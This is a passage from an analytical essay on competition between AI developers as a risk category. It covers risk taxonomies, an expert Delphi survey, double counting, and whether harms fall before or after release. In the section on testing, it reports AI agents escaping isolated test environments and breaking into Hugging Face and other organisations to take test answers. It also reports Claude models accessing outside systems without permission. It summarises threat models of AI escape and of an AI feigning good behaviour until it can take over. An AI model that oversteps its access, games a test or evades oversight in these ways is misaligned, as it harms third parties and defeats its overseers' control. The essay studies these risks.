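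The race also fits awkwardly into a scheme with separate taxonomies for causes and effects. Slattery and colleagues say that the Domain Taxonomy classifies risks by their effects, but competition is a cause. The Causal Taxonomy records nothing about a person's motive beyond whether the outcome was intentional. A release that managers rushed because of a competitor and one they rushed to save money would get the same three codes.

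The subdomain's existence doesn't show that the race is a large danger, or even a distinct one. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe its risks are or how they interact. Slattery and colleagues also looked for documents that classify risks and excluded those that discuss general sources of risk. A work that treats competition as background, without listing it as a risk, was therefore probably less likely to be included.

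### What the experts said about it

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues took its 24 risks directly from the repository, so the experts rated the race the same way they rated fraud or cyberattacks. If the researchers had used the two tiers of *ARCHES* and asked only about the first, the experts would not have rated the race.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran one with three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed every round. They assessed severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to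 how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new precautions against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

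| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

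The race ties for first on average severity but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. So the experts must have considered harms just short of catastrophe somewhat more likely from the race than from weapons. None of these rankings is secure, because the intervals overlap so much. The intervals also measure only the uncertainty in the experts' average estimate, not the sharp disagreement among individual experts about the chance of catastrophe or the possibility that the average is wrong.

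Specialists may also worry more about their own subject than other people do. When the whole panel picked three top concerns from all 24 risks, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most popular choices. The ratings can't show whether the specialists understand something that the others miss or whether people who already fear the race are the ones who study it.

Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the race's chance of catastrophe by more than half, from 16.6% to about 7%. Saeri and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the larger falls in the study: the experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may have already started, or the higher starting estimates may have had more room to fall. The last reason doesn't fully explain the result for the race, since the estimate for dangerous capabilities started higher but fell only about 44%, compared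 with 58% for the race. One expert thought developers could make the race less intense fairly easily, for instance by jointly owning an insurance company that would police its members, but was less sure about rivalry between states.

But the fall to 7% is weak evidence that the race is easy to stop. The mitigation scenario assumes that organisations and governments make an effort to reduce the risk, and in a race each of them hesitates to do so while its rivals carry on. This assumption is more favourable for the race than for other risks, because if everyone took sensible precautions, the race would be close to over.

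The experts also rated who is responsible for addressing each risk. They held the developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly responsible for most of them. They thought users and members of the public were the most exposed to harm but had at most moderate responsibility for preventing it. In the case of the race, this makes the participants responsible for addressing it, and governments may be participants too. Saeri and colleagues see a danger that competition will also tempt developers to press for weaker rules, so that developers and regulators both fail to address the risk. Listing the race in the register can assign responsibility for it without giving those responsible a reason to end it.

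### Counting the same harm twice

Some experts rated the race by harms that also belong under other risks on the list. One revised their scores, evidently upwards, after concluding that "quite severe harm scenarios can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". Another considered competition a major factor in how chatbots behave, so they gave no weight to the possibility that it causes only minor harm, citing the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. A third mentioned suicides in connection with loss of human agency, and a fourth called governance failure a direct cause of racing. The same death could therefore raise the ratings for competitive dynamics, loss of human agency and governance failure.

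Saeri and colleagues warn that some of their risks overlap or interact, although the list required separate labels. Their supplementary notes nevertheless say the list was designed to be mutually exclusive, but Slattery and colleagues don't describe it that way. Saeri and colleagues also warn against reading the ratings as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will occur, because they never asked about that and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Taken at face value, their five figures for business as usual are compatible with any chance of at least one catastrophe from 21.5% (if the other four happen only when the most likely one does) to 89.9% (if no two can happen together).

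In the first hypothetical example, the century of disasters, everything the race added was already counted under another heading. The second example includes a war over AI, which belongs under neither misuse nor accidents. In this example, at most one catastrophe can happen, so the percentages can be added.

| Catastrophe | Chance without a race | Chance with a race | Added by the race |
|---|---|---|---|
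| Misuse | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Accident | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| War over AI | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| Total | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The total risk with a race is 20%, and the race accounts for half of it. An analyst might reasonably report a risk of 6% from misuse, 12% from accidents and 10% from the race. These figures add up to 28% because 8 of the race's 10 percentage points are already counted under misuse and accidents.

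There are two consistent ways to divide up the 20%. Classifying harms by the last step before they occur gives 6% for misuse, 12% for accidents and 2% for war. Separating out whatever the race adds gives 4% for misuse, 6% for accidents and 10% for the race. The 28% comes from adding the 6% and 12% from the first division to the 10% from the second. In the first division, war is the only part of the race's effect that needs its own category. Yet the MIT repository's definition of competitive dynamics doesn't mention war, and it covers unsafe releases, whose harms are already counted under misuse and accidents.

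People who want the race on the list can reply that a list is meant to direct attention and doesn't need to be added up. This is often right. Removing misuse alone would lower the total by 6, removing accidents alone by 12, and removing the race alone by 10. A government choosing where to start would learn that the race matters more than misuse and slightly less than accidents, and it wouldn't matter for that choice that the three figures sum to 28. Slattery and colleagues recommend their subdomains as a checklist for people reviewing a product's design, and listing the same danger twice would waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time at worst.

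The reply fails when somebody adds the figures. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a total risk of up to 25%. The true total is 20%, but the figures on the regulator's list add up to 28%, so the regulator bans something it meant to allow. Even counting the rows can mislead. Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of their 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that count would change if they merged competitive dynamics with governance failure or split it into corporate and military races.

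Dividing a budget causes a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. If the ministry spends $10 million per percentage point, misuse gets $60 million, accidents get $120 million and the race gets $100 million. If the spending on the race ends it, misuse falls to 4% and accidents to 6%, which would justify only $100 million, but the ministry has set aside $180 million for them. The extra $80 million is for the 8 points that it counted twice. If the spending on the race achieves nothing, the other two budgets are the right size, so the ministry can't correct the error just by cutting them in advance.

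Giving the race a column instead of a row, as in the table above, can keep attention on it without double counting. Chin argues more generally for describing AI risks along several dimensions instead of relying on fixed categories, and points to psychiatric diagnosis as a field that combines the two. With a column, the ministry could add up the rows and still see that the race is behind half the total. But somebody would have to estimate every risk both with and without a race, and Saeri and colleagues already thought a finer breakdown would be too demanding for their experts. An expert who can guess the chance of a catastrophic accident may have no idea what it would be in a world without competition.

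## Harm done while AI is being built, before release

Analysts can sort AI harms by whether they happen before or after a system's release. The main attraction of this method is that a release date is much easier to establish than what would have happened without competition. Companies usually announce when a product goes on sale, but they rarely publish their reasons for cutting a test short.

The division also has practical uses. Before release, a developer runs the system on computers it controls and can usually switch it off. After release, thousands of customers may depend on the system, and some will use it in ways nobody tested. Customers have at least chosen to use the product, whereas someone harmed by a test that goes wrong may never have heard of it.

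Harms caused by the race to build AI can occur after release, even though companies race during development, so timing alone does not separate them from harms caused by use. In the story of Alder and Birch, the race-driven injury came two months after the release. Timing could still be the more useful way to classify harms, whatever their cause.

### When a system becomes dangerous

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, made an early attempt to sort the ways in which an AI system could become dangerous. It combines two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes. The examples in this table all come from the paper:

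| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone with access to the project alters the software to make it unsafe | Hackers reverse the goal of a system that was looking for a cure for cancer |
| By mistake | The designers give the system the wrong goal | The system mishears a command |
| Environment | Researchers obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes one bit in the computer's memory |
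| Independently | A system that improves itself develops its own goals | A system behaves well for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy worried most about systems that somebody makes dangerous on purpose, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of flaw. The table has no category for competition.

Yampolskiy's columns refer to when a system becomes dangerous, which may be long before it hurts anyone. Suppose Alder's chatbot picked up its error about blood thinners during training in March, and the man took the two drugs in July. Yampolskiy lists design mistakes in the first column and undetected mistakes in the second, so the same error could go in either. Anyone who sorts by timing therefore has to choose between the time of the flaw and the time of the injury. The injury seems the better choice, because most product flaws start before release, and sorting by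 the flaw would put most product failures in the first column.

Yampolskiy's example of an unsafe system escaping from a laboratory is harder to classify. Nobody ever intends to deploy the system, but hackers or campaigners for machine rights help it escape. Yampolskiy puts this under "after deployment", and Critch and Krueger similarly treat an escape as "involuntary deployment". If escape counts as deployment, no system can do harm outside the laboratory before deployment, and the pre-deployment category excludes the most important cases.

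### How many risks come before release

Slattery and colleagues adapted the Causal Taxonomy in *The AI risk repository* from Yampolskiy's table. Yampolskiy hadn't defined deployment, so they took it to mean use by end users and not only by developers. A developer's internal use of an unreleased system therefore counts as pre-deployment.

In the March 2026 edition, they applied the taxonomy's three questions to 86% of the risks in the database:

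| Question | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI system 42%, people 38%, other 20% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The "Other" timing category covers risks that occur both before and after deployment, and risks whose timing the original source left unclear. The lists that Slattery and colleagues collected contain nearly five times as many risks that occur after deployment as before it. But these figures count mentions, so a risk that ten authors mention counts ten times, however little harm it does. Slattery and colleagues don't claim that this balance is right, and they warn that too much attention to deployed systems may hide dangers that arise during development.

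Reports of actual incidents concern deployed systems even more often. The MIT AI Risk Repository's Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify such reports, places no more than a few per cent of any year's incidents before deployment. Another summary of the same project, *AI Incident Tracker*, gives an overall figure of 2%.

The small number of pre-release cases in the AI Incident Database doesn't show that harm before release is rare. The public database's stated subject is harms and near harms from "the deployment of artificial intelligence systems", so it would contain few cases from before deployment even if they were common. Reporting is also voluntary, and members of the public are more likely to know about a chatbot's bad advice than about a failed test inside a company.

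### Systems that got out during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how good its models were at hacking. The agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database.

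OpenAI found that the agents that breached Hugging Face had also entered four accounts on four other services, though it saw no sign of wider damage to those services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a customer of Modal Labs was among the third parties affected. The breach was also larger than it first appeared. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the research institute METR had found that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face.

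The phrase "before release" describes the test better than it describes the models. One model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the breach did not come before any planned release. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the independent investigation, estimated that it accounted for about 5% of the activity. An analyst who classified harms only by whether the model was on sale would have to split a single break-in between two categories.

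OpenAI concluded that the behaviour behind the July breach had emerged more than two months earlier, and that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by the agents. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios.

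On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar problems with its Claude models. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three occasions on which a model reached the internet during a test and then accessed real systems without permission, each time at a different organisation. The company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is about one incident in every 47,000 runs, but the average is a poor guide to the danger of any one test, since some tests give a model far more opportunity to do damage than others.

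The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, attributes Anthropic's incidents to misconfigured test environments. Its AI-generated entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates them to between April and July and reports a temporary halt in training afterwards. The entry treats the unauthorised access as directly caused by the AI systems, so it counts as direct harm, even though the faulty test environments came earlier in the causal chain.

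These cases are a good argument for treating harm before release separately. To find out the most a model can do, a developer has to test it without some of the safeguards that customers get, and OpenAI had deliberately left those safeguards off. Hugging Face's protection depended on how well OpenAI isolated the test and how closely it watched the agents, so better safeguards in the released product wouldn't have helped. After the breach, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on its research systems and acknowledged that they would slow its research.

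The breach is hard to classify by intent, however. The agents broke in to get the answers to a test, but the people running the test didn't expect them to. If a coder goes by the agents' goal, the breach was an intentional act by an AI system before deployment, a combination that applies to fewer than 2% of the risks in *The AI risk repository*.

### Internal use

A system can also do harm before release because the developer's staff rely on it in their work. Kwon and Casper count this internal use as a kind of deployment, while Slattery and colleagues place it before deployment. The disagreement matters most when a company uses an unreleased model to help build the next one.

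Suppose an AI company, Alder, lets an unreleased model make 10,000 changes a month to the software that trains its chatbots, and one change in a thousand contains a dangerous flaw. Alder's engineers catch nine of the ten flaws each month and miss one. Then a rival, Birch, pulls ahead, and Alder responds by doubling the number of changes without hiring more engineers. The engineers now catch only 70% of the flaws, so they miss 6 of the 20 each month. They would still have missed one a month without Birch, so rivalry accounts for the other five.

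A flaw can cause harm before or after release, depending on what it does. If it exposes the private records that Alder uses for training, people are harmed before any release. If it makes the next chatbot give dangerous medical advice, people are harmed after release, even though the cause was the internal use of an earlier model. A rule requiring safety tests only before a public release might catch the second problem but would come too late for the first.

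For AI that improves itself, Yampolskiy called the difference between before and after deployment "very blurry" and suggested dividing the system's history at the point where it reaches human-level intelligence or beyond. This division makes sense if the main danger is what the system can do to the company's own computers and research. A system with broad access to both could be more dangerous than a released product with very little access to anything, and releasing the first system wouldn't necessarily change that.

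A capability threshold is harder to justify for everyday harms. An internal chatbot doesn't need human-level intelligence to leak a file or mislead an employee who asks it about medicines. And it's probably easier to find out which employees had access to a system than to agree on when it reached human-level intelligence.

### Harm that needs no action by an AI system

Training a large model takes a lot of electricity. If the electricity comes from gas turbines near people's homes, the neighbours breathe the exhaust. They may also face higher bills or a less reliable supply if the local grid can't meet the extra demand. These harms can occur however well or badly the model works, and even if nobody ever uses it.

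A company without rivals would also use electricity to train AI, but a race can increase the amount. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre takes 90 days to train one model, using 216,000 megawatt-hours. If three competitors each train a similar model, they use 648,000 megawatt-hours in total. The race accounts for 432,000 of these if a single company would have trained only one model. Rivalry can also affect where the electricity comes from. A company that won't wait two years for a grid connection may install its own turbines, so the pollution affects different people even if total electricity use doesn't change.

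Pollution is hard to classify by timing because the same data centre can train one model while running another for customers. People living nearby can't tell which model caused the pollution. *The AI risk repository* gives energy use as an example of "other" timing because it occurs both before and after deployment.

Chin's distinction between two kinds of risk is more useful here. "Internalized" risks mostly affect the people involved in an activity, while "externalized" risks affect outsiders. Local air pollution is externalized whether it occurs before or after a release. A pollution charge would give even a monopolist a reason to choose cleaner power, but ending the race would not.

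Theft can harm a developer before release even if the thief never runs the stolen model. Yampolskiy notes that hackers, including government intelligence agencies, often get into unfinished software projects and steal or modify the code. If the thief later uses a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers direct harm from a model that is in use, even though its developer never released it. The theft and the attack may need separate entries in an incident record because they have different victims and could happen years apart.

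A race can encourage theft, since copying a rival's model may be quicker than building one. But criminals might also steal a model from the only company that had one, to sell it or demand a ransom.

Sabotage takes two forms that are easy to confuse. Yampolskiy is concerned with someone who has access to a system, such as a programmer, a tester or even a janitor, and alters it to make it unsafe. A rival might instead want to stop the system from working at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur) argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate others through AI. States could use anything from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and the threat might deter them from making such a bid. This is a theory about what states would do, so it can't show how often such attacks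 will happen.

If the theory is right, the period before release is especially dangerous, because an attacker who wants to prevent a powerful system has to act before its rival finishes it. Six extra months of safety testing would then give a developer more time to find faults, but would also give its rival more time to attack. Whether that extra time to attack matters would depend on how close the rival believed the system was to giving its owner an advantage.

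An attack on a data centre could kill people who work there or cut off electricity to a town, even if no AI system had done anything to cause it. Most such attacks would be second-order harms, but some wouldn't. For example, a state with no AI programme of its own might attack someone else's because it feared domination. That state wouldn't be trying to build AI first, so it wouldn't be in the race, although the programme it attacked might be.

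### Timing and cause are different lines

The following table sorts four hypothetical harms by both timing and cause.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| **Race-driven** | A state bombs a rival's data centre to stop it from finishing a powerful system first | Alder cancels its medical tests because of Birch, and a customer is hurt |
| **Not race-driven** | A developer with no competitors loses control of a test, and its agents break into a hospital's computers | A fraudster uses a voice generator to imitate a victim's relative |

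The developer in the bottom-left cell has no competitors but still needs to know what its model can do, so it may run the same kind of test as a company in a race and make the same mistake. It would also use electricity for training and might pollute its neighbourhood.

The timing of a harm can even provide no information about its cause. Suppose that 100 harms occur, 20 before release and 80 after it, and that the race caused 8 of the first group and 32 of the second, or 40% of each. Learning that a harm happened before release would not help an investigator determine whether the race had caused it. A government that dealt only with harms before release, believing that these were the ones the race caused, would miss 32 of the 40 race-driven harms. Of the 20 harms it did deal with, 12 would have other causes.

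The actual share of harm that is race-driven may well differ before and after release. It could be larger before release if, for example, rival states often attacked unfinished AI projects. Analysts would have to investigate the causes of the harms to establish this, because dates alone couldn't show it.

### How gradual a release can be

Even with these limits, classifying harms by timing would be worthwhile if people could do it consistently. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) provides some evidence that they can. Two experts separately classified 10 incidents and then agreed on a set of answers, and eight language models classified the same incidents. On the causal questions, which include timing, every model comfortably matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the two experts. These questions were the easiest of the five sets tested.

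The result is weak evidence about timing, because the score combined timing with the other two causal questions and covered only 10 incidents. If 98% of incidents in the database come after deployment, a coder who gave that answer every time would nearly always be right. A better test would include many cases like the Hugging Face breach, where the timing isn't obvious.

Establishing when a harm happened also requires somebody to notice it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it. Anthropic found its three incidents in a later review of old test runs, and some may have been several months old by then. Outsiders can often look up when a company released a product, but they usually depend on the company to tell them what happened before the release.

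A limited release can also make it unclear whether harm happened before or after release. In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available on a restricted basis. Days later, the company was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access through a vendor, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). If such a group had used the model to damage another company's systems, the damage would have come after release in the sense of access for the first outside users, but before release in the sense of general sale. Laws may have to choose one definition, but an analyst comparing incidents across companies can't assume that the companies all use the same one.

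Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The publication date is clear, but the developer can't reliably recall the copies, and other people can modify them and test their own versions. If a modified version gets out during a test, any harm it causes comes after the release of the original model and before the release of the modified one. Someone counting incidents as before or after release could accurately choose either, so they would need to know which model's release date to use.

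Companies keep changing models after releasing them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their three timing categories simplify the continuous cycle of use, monitoring and retraining that modern systems go through. If a company updates its chatbot every Friday, an accident during Thursday's tests happens before the new version is released but after the previous one was.

An incident report could avoid much of this confusion by recording who had access to the system when the harm happened, from a few researchers to the general public, and which safeguards were on. A report on the Hugging Face breach would record that it involved an internal test with reduced safeguards, a commercial model and a prototype that nobody planned to sell. For pollution or an attack on a data centre, the list of users would be largely irrelevant, and the report would need to include what the building was for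 and who was trying to finish which project.

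## Two objections: that the race is overstated, and that racing can reduce harm

Most of the analysts discussed so far assume that developers are racing and that racing makes harm more likely. Critics doubt that there is a race, at least between the United States and China, and think companies and governments often use the idea of one to justify what they wanted to do anyway. Supporters of racing question whether it makes harm more likely. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI sooner or later, so the danger depends mainly on who builds it first.

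### Is there a race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They think the talk of a race had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

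Their distinction reveals a gap in the counterfactual test. Suppose Alder's managers cancel their medical tests because they hear a false rumour that Birch is about to launch a chatbot. Birch isn't building one, so there is no competition to remove, and under the counterfactual test the race would not count as a cause of any injury that followed. Yet the managers would have finished the medical tests if they had known the truth.

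Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later became far more critical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) had been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". According to *Against racing to AGI*, his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* found nothing in China's public rhetoric, or in public evidence about its investment, to show that China was pursuing an AGI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter version of the argument, that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

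Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders hadn't made AGI a national target. The leaders mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI, partly to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power. China's latest five-year plan does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths".

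This evidence shows what China has done more clearly than why. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for them. If that's the main reason, they might start racing once they have more chips and money.

The critics also don't deny that companies race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is real but is among American companies. If Alder and Birch are both American, the objection hardly applies to them. *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and one between the two superpowers, and the critics dispute only the second.

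### Why Scharre rejects the "arms race" label

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) tested the claim that countries are in a military AI race against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires rivalry to make two or more countries raise their military spending abnormally fast. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10% and can reach 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the US defence department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that amount in a year would have raised the department's total spending by less than 1%. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1%.

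Wallace's test concerns military budgets, so it can't show whether private companies, which do most of the investing in AI, are racing. Scharre also thinks military competition in AI is dangerous even though it isn't an arms race. He calls it a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind.

One of his examples suggests that an observer could easily blame a race for haste that had another cause. The V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. The programme was behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, not on a rival's aircraft.

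### Who benefits from the story

Transformer describes several companies that invoked China to argue for policies they had other reasons to want. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that made a similar claim about SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked the rivalry in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

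*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. It cites a May 2025 Senate hearing where a Republican and a Democrat both spoke of beating China, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

China may still be racing, since a company can profit from a true story, and Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe this one. A better reason to be suspicious of the race story is that people use it to support opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports partly to stop China from reaching AGI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and thinks America wins by sharing its technology with the world. They define winning differently, but a story that can justify either policy doesn't help a government choose between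 them.

Some critics also say that the race narrative draws attention away from people harmed by existing systems. Chatham House (2023), a British foreign policy institute, describes the idea that AI development is a race as one of several entrenched assumptions that misrepresent the evidence. It warns that policies based on these assumptions could increase the risks to certain demographic groups. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to treating AGI as humanity's destiny, because this makes democratic governance, corporate accountability and the environment seem less urgent. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contrasts the effort officials put into hypothetical future systems with increasingly inadequate laws on workers' rights and algorithmic surveillance.

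But AlgorithmWatch and Noema mainly object to a preoccupation with future AI, whether or not anyone is racing to build it. Their objection applies equally to people who want to slow AI down because they fear extinction.

### Controlling risk at deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers a different reason to worry less about a race between developers. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without escaping human control. It argues that inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through society happen at different speeds. In slides about the essay, Narayanan emphasises the large gap between models and products. A race to build better models directly speeds up only invention.

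Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people can control most of the risk at deployment. Suppose Alder's chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer about blood thinners. Nobody is hurt if teachers use the chatbot to draft quizzes and check every answer, but if a pharmacy lets it advise customers unsupervised, some of them may end up in hospital. A rule that a pharmacist must check the advice would protect customers whether Alder had skipped its tests because it was racing Birch, to save money or by mistake.

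This approach works less well for harm before deployment. Rules for pharmacies would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Better defences at Hugging Face might have, and such defences are close to the "resilience" that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against catastrophic risks. They also consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. Anyone who expects AI to far surpass people will be less confident that users can keep it under control.

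The essay also isn't a general argument against regulation. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, the essay's reasoning doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

### How a belief in a race can start one

Scharre advises governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race, because the claim may encourage other states to take shortcuts in testing. The final payoff table in *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, can be used to show how a belief might fulfil itself. Two states each choose whether to race, and higher numbers are better:

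| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both states do best if both hold back, but holding back alone is the worst outcome for whoever does it. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will race. Holding back is then worth 5(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, so racing is the better choice if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

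Suppose each state initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will race, and both hold back. Speeches and newspaper advertisements then persuade A that the chance is 70%. A starts racing, B sees this and does the same, and each ends up with 1 instead of 5. A's prediction has come true, even though B had been planning to hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care about the order of the payoffs, not their exact values, so the two-thirds threshold is only an illustration. If a state did better by racing no matter what its rival did, as the pro-racing view assumes, its beliefs about the rival wouldn't affect its choice.

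Talk of a race can also weaken advocates of caution in a rival country. The US government declared at the start of its July 2025 AI Action Plan that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and that a Chinese participant there said it made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

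### The case for a careful leader

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Because China was still in contention, he argued, "the free world's very survival" would be at stake (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). The essay also called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy supply.

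Some heads of leading laboratories, including Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. According to Transformer, Amodei described an "entente" strategy in a 2024 essay, in which allied countries would expand their AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming democracies. Countries that refused would face the allies' stronger military.

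The AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative", but its main route to dominance is wide adoption of American technology, and several of the administration's key officials and advisers don't think AGI is near. So the plan is a case for competing with China, but not necessarily for a careful developer reaching AGI first.

Racing could make the world safer, as an example with invented figures shows. Alder is a careful AI company, and its rival Birch is not. If Alder holds back, Birch builds AGI first and runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. If Alder races, each company has an even chance of finishing first. Both hurry, so the risk is 24% if Birch wins and 10% if Alder wins, which is more than Alder would accept if it had no rival. The overall risk is (10% + 24%) ÷ 2 = 17%, so Alder's racing reduces it by three percentage points even though it makes both companies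 less careful.

A comfortable lead could reduce it further, because Alder could pause for safety work without being overtaken. Supporters also argue that safety work depends on advanced AI. Researchers can't easily tell whether a method that controls today's systems will control much stronger ones until they have stronger ones to study. Those stronger systems could also do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

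Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability between states.

### Competing on reliability

Competition can also reduce harm if customers choose the safer product. Alder originally skipped its medical tests because that would cost $4 million in expected accidents, while waiting to run them would cost $10 million. Suppose hospitals now insist on published medical test results, and their contracts are worth $8 million to Alder. Skipping the tests would now cost $12 million, more than waiting, so Alder runs them. Birch's presence may even help, because hospitals can buy from Birch if Alder can't produce the results.

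Armies want reliable products too. Scharre notes that military equipment often has to withstand harsher conditions than commercial equipment, even if this makes it heavier or harder to use. The V-22's buyers presumably wanted a reliable aircraft, yet the programme skipped two-thirds of the tests for the airflow effect.

Customers can reward only the reliability they can check, and they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A hospital might notice if Alder's chatbot gave bad advice about medicines, but it would be much less likely to notice that Alder was testing hacking agents on a poorly isolated network.

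### What the winner would still face

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interests. They list five kinds of catastrophe, meaning events at least as bad as the deaths of 100 million people:

- AGI with goals that conflict with human values takes over.
- Somebody uses obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
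- Repeated disruptions from AI weaken society until it collapses.
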